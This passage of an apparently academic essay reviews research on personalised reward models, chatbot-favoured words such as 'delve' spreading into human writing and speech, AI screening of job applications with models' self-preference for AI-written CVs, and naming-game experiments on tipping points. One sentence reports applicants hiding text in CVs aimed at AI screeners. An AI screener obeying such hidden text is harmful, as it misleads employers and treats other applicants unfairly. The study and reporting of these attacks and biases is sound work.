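*V* is a set of features that all users share, *w* is how much the whole group values each feature, and *d(u)* is how far user *u* departs from those group values. Setting every *d(u)* to zero reduces the personal models to a single shared one, so the researchers could measure what the personal part added.

The method correctly predicted about 67 percent of new choices by 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing reward model predicted 64 percent. Removing the personal part of the method changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the improvement came from a better estimate of what the group had in common. The personal part also did not reliably improve accuracy on PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries.

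The method can detect personal tastes if they are strong enough. With 60 simulated users whose preferences often conflicted, a user's own model predicted 91 percent of choices, while a shared model predicted only 52 percent. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. They can therefore rule out strong personal differences like those they planted, but not weaker ones or ones their representation of the replies doesn't capture. The raters may have mostly judged by shared standards of quality, or their individual choices may have been too inconsistent to learn from, as the choices of people who returned after three days suggest.

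They also found that a formatting error had inflated the accuracy of LoRe, an earlier personalised method. Its published code stored the preferred replies as ordinary text and the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred reply by its punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

Results from simulated users need similar caution. *PAFO* (2026) tests whether personal reward models are fair to people with unusual tastes, but some of its users belong to invented types, such as "academy" (60 percent of the population) and "literature" (5 percent). Such a test can show that a method would serve minorities with clear and consistent tastes, but not that real people's tastes are so easy to separate. Personal reward models still have the right aim for tasks that depend on taste, and the practical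 difficulty is getting enough good evidence about each person.

### Experts and communities of taste

Someone might object that taste is not so private. Wine has professional judges, jazz has critics, and fans of horror films share standards that outsiders don't understand. People also get their tastes from others. Maria may find jokes about fish funny only because her family told them when she was small.

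Her taste came from her family, but their opinion doesn't determine what is funny for her now. If they all grew tired of fish jokes and she went on laughing, the jokes would still be good ones for her. The politeness of the guest's reply, by contrast, depends on what everyone else accepts, and would change with it even if the guest's feelings stayed the same.

Experts on wine or jazz do two things that are easy to confuse. They can say whether a wine is typical of its region or a solo fits its style. These are questions about a category, and a novice can get them wrong. Experts can also point out something a listener missed, and she may then enjoy the music more, but this doesn't show that she was wrong about having been bored before.

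The objection is right that many real tasks involve both kinds of standard. Suppose Maria is getting married, and her brother, who will conduct the wedding, asks a chatbot to write everything he has to say. Suppose also that local law requires him to use certain words. The text then has to meet at least four standards:

| Part of the text | Standard | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The words that marry the couple | Law | Compare them with the legal requirement |
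| Thanks to both sets of parents | Politeness | Ask people who know what each family expects |
| A story about the couple, then a toast | Genre | Ask people who know this kind of speech |
| The joke about two fish in a tank | Maria's taste | Find out whether Maria laughs |

If the chatbot leaves out the required words but does everything else superbly, a grader might give the four parts 0, 9, 9 and 9. The average of 6.75 suggests a decent speech, but the couple may not be married. A grader should treat the legal words as a condition the text has to meet, because charm elsewhere can't make up for missing them. The judgment of a registrar who knows the law counts for more than that of a hundred delighted guests on whether the

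 legal words are right, though Maria's counts for more than the registrar's on the joke.

Two standards can also conflict. Maria might love a joke that the groom's grandparents would consider rude at a wedding. The joke then deserves a high mark for her taste and a low one for manners, and both marks are correct. If the raters give only an overall score of 5, a reward model can't learn from it whether the speech was funny, rude, or both. Coyne recommends separate training processes for different qualities partly for this reason, but admits that developers must still decide how to weigh them. Here, the couple should probably decide whether amusing Maria is worth offending the groom's grandparents.

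## Words favoured by chatbots entering human speech

A wedding speech from a chatbot also has to sound natural to the guests, which depends on how people around them talk. If people started to talk more like chatbots, the same speech could sound more natural. Word choice is a good place to look for this kind of effect because researchers can count words in millions of old texts and recordings, while nobody has comparable records of how dinner guests refuse food. English also has no equivalent of the Bluebook's editors, so a word is right for a purpose largely because people use it that way and others accept it.

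Researchers have followed the word "delve" most closely. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and when people asked early versions to polish a text, they often used "delve" where a person would have written "explore" or "examine". They also overused "underscore", "showcase", "meticulous" and "boast" (as in "the town boasts two museums"). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that this overuse comes from training on human feedback. If so, it began with the choices of the people who rated the models' replies.

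### What scientific papers can show

The change in scientific writing is large. The same review describes an analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The analysis implies that authors had put at least 13.5 percent of the 2024 abstracts through a language model. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that 0.8 percent of articles from the publisher MDPI contained "underscores" in 2021, and 22.8 percent did in 2025.

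Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tested 14,484 common words in 2.5 million full papers. After 2022, 796 words surged, 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen", and 71 rose and then dropped, including "delve", which peaked in 2024. They call the affected vocabulary negligible compared with the tens of millions of distinct words in the papers. But the affected words make up about 7 percent of the common words they tested, which seems a fairer comparison.

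None of this shows that scientists have adopted the words. A biologist who asks a chatbot to polish her abstract and pastes in the result adds to the count for "underscores", even if she would never use the word. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words a model overuses became more common in news writing while matched comparison words did not, but journalists can paste text too. Someone chatting on a podcast has to come up with the words herself, so unscripted speech is better evidence that people have picked them up.

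### Estimating how often people would have said "delve"

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of speech. Its 2026 version covers English-language podcasts from 2017 to April 2026. The researchers kept 824,634 of 1.4 million episodes. Each had at least two people taking turns to speak in a ten-minute stretch from the middle, and a program had classified the speech as unscripted. The program was trained on 399 episodes that three people had rated by listening for hesitations, repetitions and fillers such as "um", and it was right about 90 percent of the time. The researchers also removed misleading matches, such as mentions of Taylor Swift when counting the adjective "swift".

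To measure ChatGPT's effect, they needed to know how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. Nobody can observe that, so they estimated it with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other words that stands in for the missing history. They built it in four steps:

1. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people had switched from "explore" to "delve", for example, "explore" would have fallen, and comparing the two would exaggerate the rise.
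2. They kept only words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do.
3. From these, they chose the 100 words whose use had most resembled that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
4. They gave each word a weight, so that the mixture followed "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.

If *y* is a word's frequency on a logarithmic scale and *w* its weight, the expected frequency of "delve" in month *t* is:

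w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀(t)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. "Arc" received 24 percent of the weight, "dose" 20 percent, "convey" 16 percent, "trauma" 12 percent and "Mars" 11 percent. These words have little to do with delving, but they only have to show how the use of "delve" would probably have continued. If the mixture predicts that 100 episodes will contain "delve" and 144 do, the word's use is 44 percent above the expected level.

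These are the results, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Mixed sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

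The evidence that "delve" became more common in science and technology podcasts is convincing. The researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead, and none departed from its predicted use as sharply as "delve". Removing the ten shows that used "delve" most made almost no difference. The later fall below the expected level is less certain. In science and technology, the interval for that fall includes zero, so the use of "delve" may only have returned to normal there.

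Other words rose as well. Yakura and colleagues ranked 3,535 words by how much ChatGPT's editing increased their frequency in texts. Twenty-eight of the top 36 words became more common in speech relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly declined. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels even after "delve" had fallen. When the researchers substituted 28 earlier dates for ChatGPT's release, the top words showed no such acceleration on average, so a longer-running trend is an unlikely explanation.

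Words that ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become rarer in speech, but "good" and "happen" became rarer in scientific papers. This difference suggests that much of the change in papers comes from models editing the text.

The method assumes that ChatGPT hasn't affected how often people use the comparison words. If it has changed speech more generally, the estimate captures only the difference between its effects on the words it favours and on the comparison words. The podcasts also can't show whether a speaker got a word from a chatbot, an article or a colleague.

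### Picking up a chatbot's words in a game

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. Each of 496 people played twelve rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". After each round, participants described the picture aloud. After the game, they spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then described new pictures without the chatbot.

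In these last descriptions, people used the chatbot's word 58 percent and the alternative 23 percent of the time. (They sometimes used both or neither.) When they had to choose between the two words for a picture, they chose the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The word each person heard was chosen at random, so their earlier preferences can't explain the result. But the break lasted only three minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would last a week. "Mug" and "cup" were also both acceptable from the start. The chatbot affected which of them people used, and that is easier than getting people to accept a word they had considered wrong.

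### A smaller study of unscripted podcasts

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, about half from before 2022 and half from after. They tracked how often speakers used 20 words that earlier research had linked to AI, and 87 synonyms for comparison. Use of the AI-linked words rose by a weighted average of about 23 percent, while use of the synonyms hardly changed.

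"Delve" rose by 47 percent, close to the 44 percent that Yakura and colleagues found, but it went from about 30 occurrences to about 50, too few to rule out chance. "Boast" and "surpass" clearly rose, and "realm" and "crucial" clearly fell, although models overuse both. "Align" rose too, perhaps because more guests were discussing how to align AI with human values.

This study is weaker evidence about the cause. Anderson and colleagues took the same number of episodes of each podcast from both periods, but the episodes differed in length, and the *Lex Fridman* podcast grew from about a fifth of the words to nearly a third. Some of the change may therefore reflect one host and his guests. Anderson and colleagues also did not estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, and many of the words that AI overuses were already becoming more common before 2022. They leave open whether AI started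 the change or sped up one already under way. The synthetic control handles this problem better because its comparison words had followed similar trends before the release.

### Why "delve" became less common

People may have stopped saying "delve" because they came to associate it with AI. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) describes how this could happen. A model that overuses a word exposes many people to it, and some of them adopt it. As the word spreads, people begin to recognise it as typical of AI. They may then hear it as formulaic or inauthentic and avoid it, a sequence Han calls boom and bust. But a word can also spread unnoticed and become an ordinary choice, as "boast" may have done. Or it may never catch on, perhaps because people are used to the words they already have. "Underscore", which became less common in podcasts after ChatGPT's release, could be an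 example.

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) argue that researchers began avoiding words associated with ChatGPT. Their evidence is the timing of changes in abstracts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified "intricate", "realm" and several other words as typical of ChatGPT, and use of these words began to fall in April. OpenAI did not release its next model, GPT-4o, until May, and Geng and Trotta argue that a fall caused by new models would have come later. Meanwhile, use of "significant" kept rising. ChatGPT overuses that word too, but it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion.

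The rival explanation is that newer models use "delve" less. Yakura and colleagues had several OpenAI models revise scientific abstracts, then compared the odds of finding "delve" in the revised and original versions. The odds were about 380 times higher after revision by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 times higher with GPT-4 Turbo and 40 times higher with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 they were 0.7 times the original odds, so it uses the word less than people do. The GPT-4 Turbo version tested dates from 9 April 2024, so the models were already changing when the abstracts did, which weakens Geng and Trotta's argument. But GPT-4 Turbo was still adding "delve" to many texts, since it multiplied the odds by 100.

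According to *Beyond Via* (2026), newer models favour "via" and "beyond" in the titles of papers, and both words became unusually common in real titles only in 2025. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) tested five models and found that the words they favoured depended more on the model's year than on the company that made it. In Korean abstracts, words typical of 2024 models have been getting less common, while those typical of 2026 models have been getting more common. Anyone who uses a word list from 2024 to detect AI writing will therefore miss much of it.

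The two explanations may also be connected. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found the same spike and fall in papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, and it suggests that models may have stopped producing the words after these became publicly known as signs of AI writing. If developers were responding to complaints, the models changed partly because people had stopped accepting the words.

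Podcasts help to separate the explanations, because no model supplies a speaker's words as she talks. If people had only stopped meeting "delve" in chatbots' replies, its use should have returned to the expected level. In the mixed sample it fell to 35 percent below that level, which suggests that people were avoiding the word, although reading a lot of text from GPT-5 might have a similar effect. Avoidance alone does not explain why speakers kept using "meticulous" and "showcase" more than expected, even though researchers had named "meticulous" and "showcasing" as signs of ChatGPT in the same spring of 2024. Perhaps these words never became as notorious as "delve". Han suggests that a better test would compare words that models favour equally but that differ in how widely people recognise them as AI-like.

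### When sounding like AI counts against a text

If people do avoid "delve" because it sounds like AI, chatbots have changed a standard in a way that counts against their own writing. "This paper delves into the causes of asthma" would have attracted no comment in 2021. By 2025, a reader might have taken it as a sign that the author had not written her own abstract. The new standard also hurts people who have always used the word. Yakura and colleagues add that people who rely on chatbots to write formal English as a second language could face a new stigma.

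*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) provides some direct evidence of a backlash. Some readers who learned that AI had helped to write a text criticised its "mechanical" or "unnatural" style. One, commenting on a letter of encouragement, had wanted it to be in the writer's "own voice". Since these readers knew about the AI, their comments don't show that they would have objected to the wording alone.

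*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing. One annotator suspected AI in 73 percent of the 2026 passages with the phrase and 34 percent of those without it. For a second annotator, the figures were 50 and 17 percent. Both annotators knew what the researchers expected to find, but two people who did not know showed the same effect. Suspecting AI correlated only weakly with finding the phrase annoying (at most 0.26).

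The em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, is another well-known sign of AI writing, but unlike "delve", it has not become less common. In *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, Czuma (2026) counted how many health research papers on the website medRxiv had at least one em dash in their Discussion section. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) counted em dashes without spaces around them in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress.

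| Year | Discussion sections with an em dash | Unspaced em dashes per 1,000 characters of press releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.6% | 0.100 |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 0.104 |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.105 |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 0.116 |
| 2025 | 20.3% | 0.217 |

In the first four months of 2026, 20.9 percent of the Discussion sections had an em dash, so the rise had at least slowed. Some authors may have been deleting dashes while others started using AI, which the total would not show. The counts also can't show who typed a particular dash, but in 2025 em dashes were more common in papers whose authors declared using AI (32.1 percent) than in the rest (19.9 percent).

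The result for press releases is exploratory because the data failed a check that Czuma had set in advance. Too many of the standard opening lines, which contain dashes, remained after cleaning. A new Congress also brought new staff in 2025, but the dashes nearly doubled even in the 224 offices that appeared in every year of the data.

### More common does not mean correct

A form can become more common without becoming correct. The Associated Press style for American press writing puts spaces around a dash, while the Chicago style for books leaves them out. Unspaced dashes doubled in the press releases in 2025, but an office that had been following AP style was still making a mistake each time it used one, unless it had switched to a different style.

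Ordinary vocabulary has no such rulebook, so it is harder to tell common usage from correct usage. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) denies that a statistical regularity in how people use an expression amounts to a norm about how they should use it. In Bicchieri's terms, hearing "delve" more often may give people an empirical expectation that others will say it, but not a normative one.

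"Delving into a subject" was correct English in 2021 and remained correct as its use rose and then fell. Its correctness would not have been constant if chatbots had instead popularised a mistake, such as "delving a subject", and people had come to accept it. None of these studies reports such a change.

The change is more likely to be in which words suit an occasion. An editor who strikes "delve" from an abstract in 2026 probably thinks the word will make a poor impression on readers, not that the author has misunderstood it. She may be right even if the author wrote every sentence himself. Word counts can't show whether she is. Researchers would have to ask editors which words they remove, and ask readers both what they think of "delve" and what they believe other readers think. As with the rule about veils, readers' own opinions could differ from what they believe others think.

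## Job applications written and screened by AI

Like an editor who strikes "delve" from an abstract, people who write CVs have to guess how readers will react, and those readers can turn them down for a job. Whether a CV should open with a personal summary, run to two pages or include a photograph depends largely on which CVs get interviews in that country and trade. Applicants copy what seems to work, so screeners' choices keep these norms in force. This applies only to how a CV presents its facts, because a recruiter's approval can't make a false job title true.

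Language models now write many CVs and screen some of them, so a model may be choosing between a person's writing and its own.

### How many employers screen with AI

Surveys disagree widely about how many employers screen job applications with AI. SHRM, an American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27 percent of organisations used AI in recruiting. That includes scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, so the share that screens CVs with AI may be lower. Large employers use AI more, with 60 percent of those with at least 5,000 staff using it somewhere in HR. But in a June 2026 poll by Resume Genius, which sells CV-building software, 58 percent of American hiring managers said they used AI to screen applications.

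It is even less clear how often a model rejects an applicant before a person has looked. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey in which 65 percent of hiring managers said this happens. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers another, in which only 6 percent said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19 percent said it screened some out using rules that people had set. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. It seems safe to say that AI screening is common, but not that a model alone screens most applicants.

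### Do models favour their own writing?

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for it with 2,245 CVs from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. They removed the short summary that introduces each CV, gave a model the rest, and asked it to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then acted as the screener and had to choose the stronger of the two summaries, which it saw in random order, without the rest of the CV or a job advert.

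The measure of self-preference is the gap between how often the model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. If *p* is the share of pairs in which it chose its own, the gap is:

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A gap of 82 points therefore means that the model chose its own summary 91 percent of the time. Some later work misreports the gap as that percentage. Eight of the nine models had gaps of 26 to 98 points.

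A model might choose its own summary because it really is clearer. Xu and colleagues therefore adjusted statistically for length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the CV. These are the adjusted gaps, with the shares they imply, both calculated from the published regression coefficients:

| Model | Adjusted gap, in points | Share of pairs in which it would choose its own summary |
|---|---|---|
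| GPT-4o | 82 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 84% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | 49% |

Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge 30 pairs of summaries each without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 still tended to choose their own summaries in pairs where people thought the human-written one was better.

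The summaries in a pair described the same person but did not always contain the same facts. In one published example, the human summary mentions neither a degree nor a second language, while GPT-4o's mentions both. The researchers had told the screener to judge relevance, skills and experience, so choosing the summary with more qualifications was reasonable. A second version of the experiment partly addressed this problem by having the models polish the existing summary, with instructions to preserve the candidate's experience and qualifications. Most models still favoured their own versions, though the gaps were generally smaller.

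It is also unclear whether the models favoured their own writing or AI writing in general. Each model compared human summaries only with its own, so either preference would produce the same result. Comparisons between models suggest that a general preference explains much of the effect. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points, and Llama 3.3 showed little preference for its own. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own, by 12 to 16 points after adjustment. The distinction matters for the norms of CV writing because a shared preference would push all applicants towards one style, while separate preferences would reward applicants who happened to guess which model the employer used.

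### The effect on a shortlist, and two remedies

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. In each run they entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model then picked four of the ten CVs, so an unbiased screener would pick two of each kind on average. Over 30 runs in each occupation, the AI versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture. Real employers don't receive two versions of every CV, and many use other screening steps, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

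Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small models and took the majority vote of all three.

| Screener | Original gap | After the instruction | After the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

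Much of the vote's effect may come from adding noise, although it looks like the better remedy. The small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, chose human summaries about as often as their own. If two coin flips replaced them, the flips would disagree half the time, leaving the original screener to decide. The rest of the time they would match and settle the vote at random. This alone would halve the gap, from 82 points to 41 for GPT-4o, but it would also weaken the screener's ability to recognise a better CV. An employer should therefore check that a panel like this can still distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

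### A larger test with newer models

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used cover letters instead of CV summaries. Eleven models each wrote letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, and nine of those models scored all the letters from 1 to 10. The experiment shows how the models score one another's letters, but it can't confirm the preference for AI over human writing because no person wrote any of the letters.

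The screeners largely agreed about which models wrote the best letters, with an average rank correlation of 0.63. With the CV included, the correlation fell to 0.27 and the most favoured writer's advantage shrank from 0.45 points to 0.12. Self-preference varied by screener. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points with the CV included, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own no advantage.

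These are small differences on a ten-point scale, but they can matter near a cut-off. In the worst pairing, stronger candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop, and weaker candidates used DeepSeek V3.2. The choice of model pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Noise in the scores pushed out about two more, as it did even when everyone used the same model.

Pagan and colleagues traced the scores to measurable features of the writing. The screeners rewarded closeness in meaning to the job advert most, followed by readability. Once these and similar features were accounted for, knowing which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more about its score. Xu and colleagues had suggested that models favour text they recognise as their own, citing earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.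 The newer result fits a simpler explanation, that models reward certain features and some models write with more of them. Part of the preference also looks sensible, since human employers want letters that address the job too.

### From a model's preference to a new norm

Models could change what counts as a good CV only if they rewarded a style, applicants copied it, advisers taught it, and human recruiters came to expect it. Xu and colleagues suggest that a favoured style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, but they simulated only single rounds.

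The experiments give good evidence that models reward a style, at least when they follow researchers' instructions. Employers' systems may behave differently. The rewarded style may also change with each new model. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, lists this drift among the risks of using language models.

Some evidence suggests that applicants respond to AI screening. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of employers in Britain and Ireland, a quarter of whom had seen CVs with hidden text aimed at AI screeners. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) describes people rewriting their CVs to get past the software. But earlier the same month, *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reported that young applicants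 were rewriting theirs because they feared sounding like AI.

Advisers are also divided. One career expert quoted in CPA Practice Advisor says the biggest mistake is "assuming a human reads their resume first", and recommends making the job advert's keywords easy to spot. This is advice to match the advert rather than to write like a chatbot. In *Even professional CV writers are warning not to use AI*, Hale (2026) reports advice against using AI to write a CV at all.

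The best available evidence is against the inference that human recruiters will come to expect the style. That evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where people apply for short-term jobs with a brief letter and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models spread, a letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. Once a chatbot could tailor a letter in seconds, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job.

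Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's launch of an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It fell more among experienced employers, and employers overall gave more weight to workers' past ratings. If employers had come to expect tailored letters, they should have penalised untailored ones more, which would have strengthened the correlation.

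Some recruiters reject applications that seem artificial. In Kitson's survey, 89 percent of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications looked fake or AI-generated. An applicant may therefore need one style to pass an AI screening model and another to convince the person who reads the CV next.

### Whether a model's choices count as acceptance

Suppose a polished AI style spreads only because screening models score it higher, and recruiters don't care about it. Whether a plain CV is then a bad one depends on whether models can belong to the group whose acceptance sets the rules for CVs.

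One view is that only people and their institutions can accept a rule, and a model applies a standard that its owner has adopted. An employer wants applicants with relevant experience and uses a model to find them, much as a law journal might use a program that applies the Bluebook. If the model picks a weaker candidate because her summary is more polished, it has applied the employer's standard wrongly, as Hart's scorer can misapply the scoring rule. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) fits this view well, since it gives a model sample CVs so that its judgements follow a particular recruiter's preferences. Xu and colleagues seem to assume something similar when they call self-preference a bias, because that implies the model is departing from a standard.

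This view is harder to apply to employers who have never thought about style. They have no standard for the model to misapply, so the model follows its own pattern of choices. An employer that learns about this pattern and keeps using the model has arguably accepted it, but that acceptance still comes from the employer rather than the model.

The opposing view is that a reliable pattern of reward is enough. A model that rejects plain CVs affects an applicant the same way as a recruiter who does. Leibo and colleagues define a norm by patterns of approval and disapproval, so nobody has to endorse the rule privately. They also deliberately describe people and AI systems in the same terms, which makes it harder to exclude a model just because it isn't human.

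But reward alone can't be enough. People who leave their umbrellas at home reliably get wet when it rains, but they have broken no rule. Leibo and colleagues' definition excludes this case because rain conveys no disapproval and follows no precedent. An automatic rejection may convey disapproval, but that disapproval is probably the employer's. If a thousand companies use the same model, their identical choices may come from that model rather than from a thousand recruiters following precedent. Leibo and colleagues also say that humans ultimately make all judgements about whether an AI behaves appropriately, and that an AI's membership of a community depends partly on whether people recognise it as a member.

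An employer can still let a model decide particular cases. If the model's decision is final, the applicants it selects are on the shortlist, just as a pitch counts as a strike if the umpire calls it one. This doesn't give the model authority over what makes a CV good.

Researchers could test the two views by showing employers the applicants whom their model rejected for a plain style but whom their own recruiters would have interviewed. If the employers called these rejections mistakes and corrected the model, the model had been applying their standard badly. If they said the applicants should have written differently, they would have adopted the style the model selects for, and both views could explain the new norm.

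The case is harder to interpret if employers reject the style even after learning about it, but models go on rewarding it. Researchers could then tell some applicants that only a person would read their CVs. If those applicants immediately dropped the style, they had probably been adapting to a machine rather than following a norm. If they kept it and criticised others for writing plainly, there would be a norm among applicants that employers had never accepted. Even this would not fully support the view that reward is enough, because the applicants' expectations of one another might now be sustaining the norm. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to find out whether applicants still treated a plain CV as wrong after learning that other applicants didn't mind it.

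## How a committed minority overturns a convention

Researchers can watch two dozen people settle on a name for a face more easily than they can watch a norm for CVs take hold across a job market. In the naming game, players meet in pairs and try to use the same name for the same thing. All the names are equally good, so whichever one the group settles on is close to a convention in Lewis's sense. Once everyone uses that name, researchers can test how many determined players it takes to replace it.

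### How a group agrees on a name

The simplest version comes from Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Each player has a list of names, which is empty at first. In every round, chance picks one speaker and one hearer, who follow three rules:

1. The speaker says a name from her list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer's list doesn't contain that name, he adds it.
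3. If his list does contain it, the round is a success, and both players delete every other name.

Here is how four players might name a photograph of a woman:

| Round | What happens | Ana's list | Ben's list | Cara's list | Dan's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana says "Mary" to Ben | Mary | Mary | – | – |
| 2 | Cara says "Lucy" to Dan | Mary | Mary | Lucy | Lucy |
| 3 | Ben says "Mary" to Cara | Mary | Mary | Lucy, Mary | Lucy |
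| 4 | Ana says "Mary" to Cara | Mary | Mary | Mary | Lucy |
| 5 | Cara says "Mary" to Dan | Mary | Mary | Mary | Lucy, Mary |
| 6 | Dan says "Mary" to Ben | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |

After round 2 the group was evenly split, and nobody counted votes or saw the other players' lists. "Mary" won because of who happened to meet whom. Dan could have said "Lucy" in round 6. Ben would then have added it to his list, and the contest would have continued.

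One name must win eventually. Whatever the lists contain, one player might happen to speak to each of the others twice, using the same name every time. The first time, a hearer who lacks the name adds it, and the second time he deletes everything else. If the chance of such a run is at least *p*, the chance that the group still disagrees after *k* stretches of that length is at most:

(1 − p)ᵏ

This shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. Simulations, unlike the argument, show how long agreement takes. With 1,000 players, about 500 names circulate at the peak, then one takes over quite suddenly.

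### Overturning a name with a quarter of the group

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online to play a similar game for money, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players looked at the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. A match earned each player 10 cents and a mismatch cost each 10 cents, according to the paper's supplementary materials. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but they didn't know how many others were in the group.

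Every group soon settled on a name. Then players secretly working for the researchers all switched to a different name and kept using it whatever their partners typed. In five groups, these committed players made up less than 25 percent of the total (21 percent at most), and they failed every time. A few people tried the new name, but on average only 6 percent of the other players were using it at the end. In the other five groups, the committed players made up 25 to 31 percent, and they won over at least 72 percent of the rest. One group that held out had just one fewer committed player than a group that gave way.

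The right answer in this game is whatever your partner types, so typing the same name lost people money before the convention changed and earned them money afterward.

Centola and colleagues had used a model to predict that a committed quarter of a group could overturn the convention of the other three quarters. In the model, each player uses the name she has met most often in about her last 12 rounds, a rule that correctly predicted about 80 percent of people's choices. Suppose everyone except the committed players still uses the old name. If the committed players are 15 percent of the group, the chance that someone has met the new name in at least seven of her last 12 rounds is about 0.07 percent. If they are 25 percent, the chance is about 1.4 percent, roughly twenty times higher. Each person who switches, even briefly, makes the others a little more likely to meet the new name. Once the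 committed group is above the threshold size, the new name spreads faster than people abandon it, whereas in a smaller group's case converts go back to the old name before they have converted enough others.

Centola and colleagues say that the 25 percent figure from this game isn't universal. In their model, the threshold rises to about 40 percent if players remember their last 100 rounds, and falls below 10 percent if they like the new name twice as much as the old one. The experiment also had only ten groups, and the players had no reason to care about the old name beyond a few cents. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates from outside the laboratory that range from 0.3 percent for some linguistic, social and political changes to 40 percent for women in leadership. That range is too wide for anyone to apply one convention's threshold to another.

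### What copies of a language model do

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with language models. A typical group had 24 copies of one model, which chose from ten letters of the alphabet. Each copy's prompt listed its last five rounds and described a game with one other player, in which both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt didn't mention a group. Groups of all four models tested still agreed on a letter, and three of the four did so within about 15 rounds.

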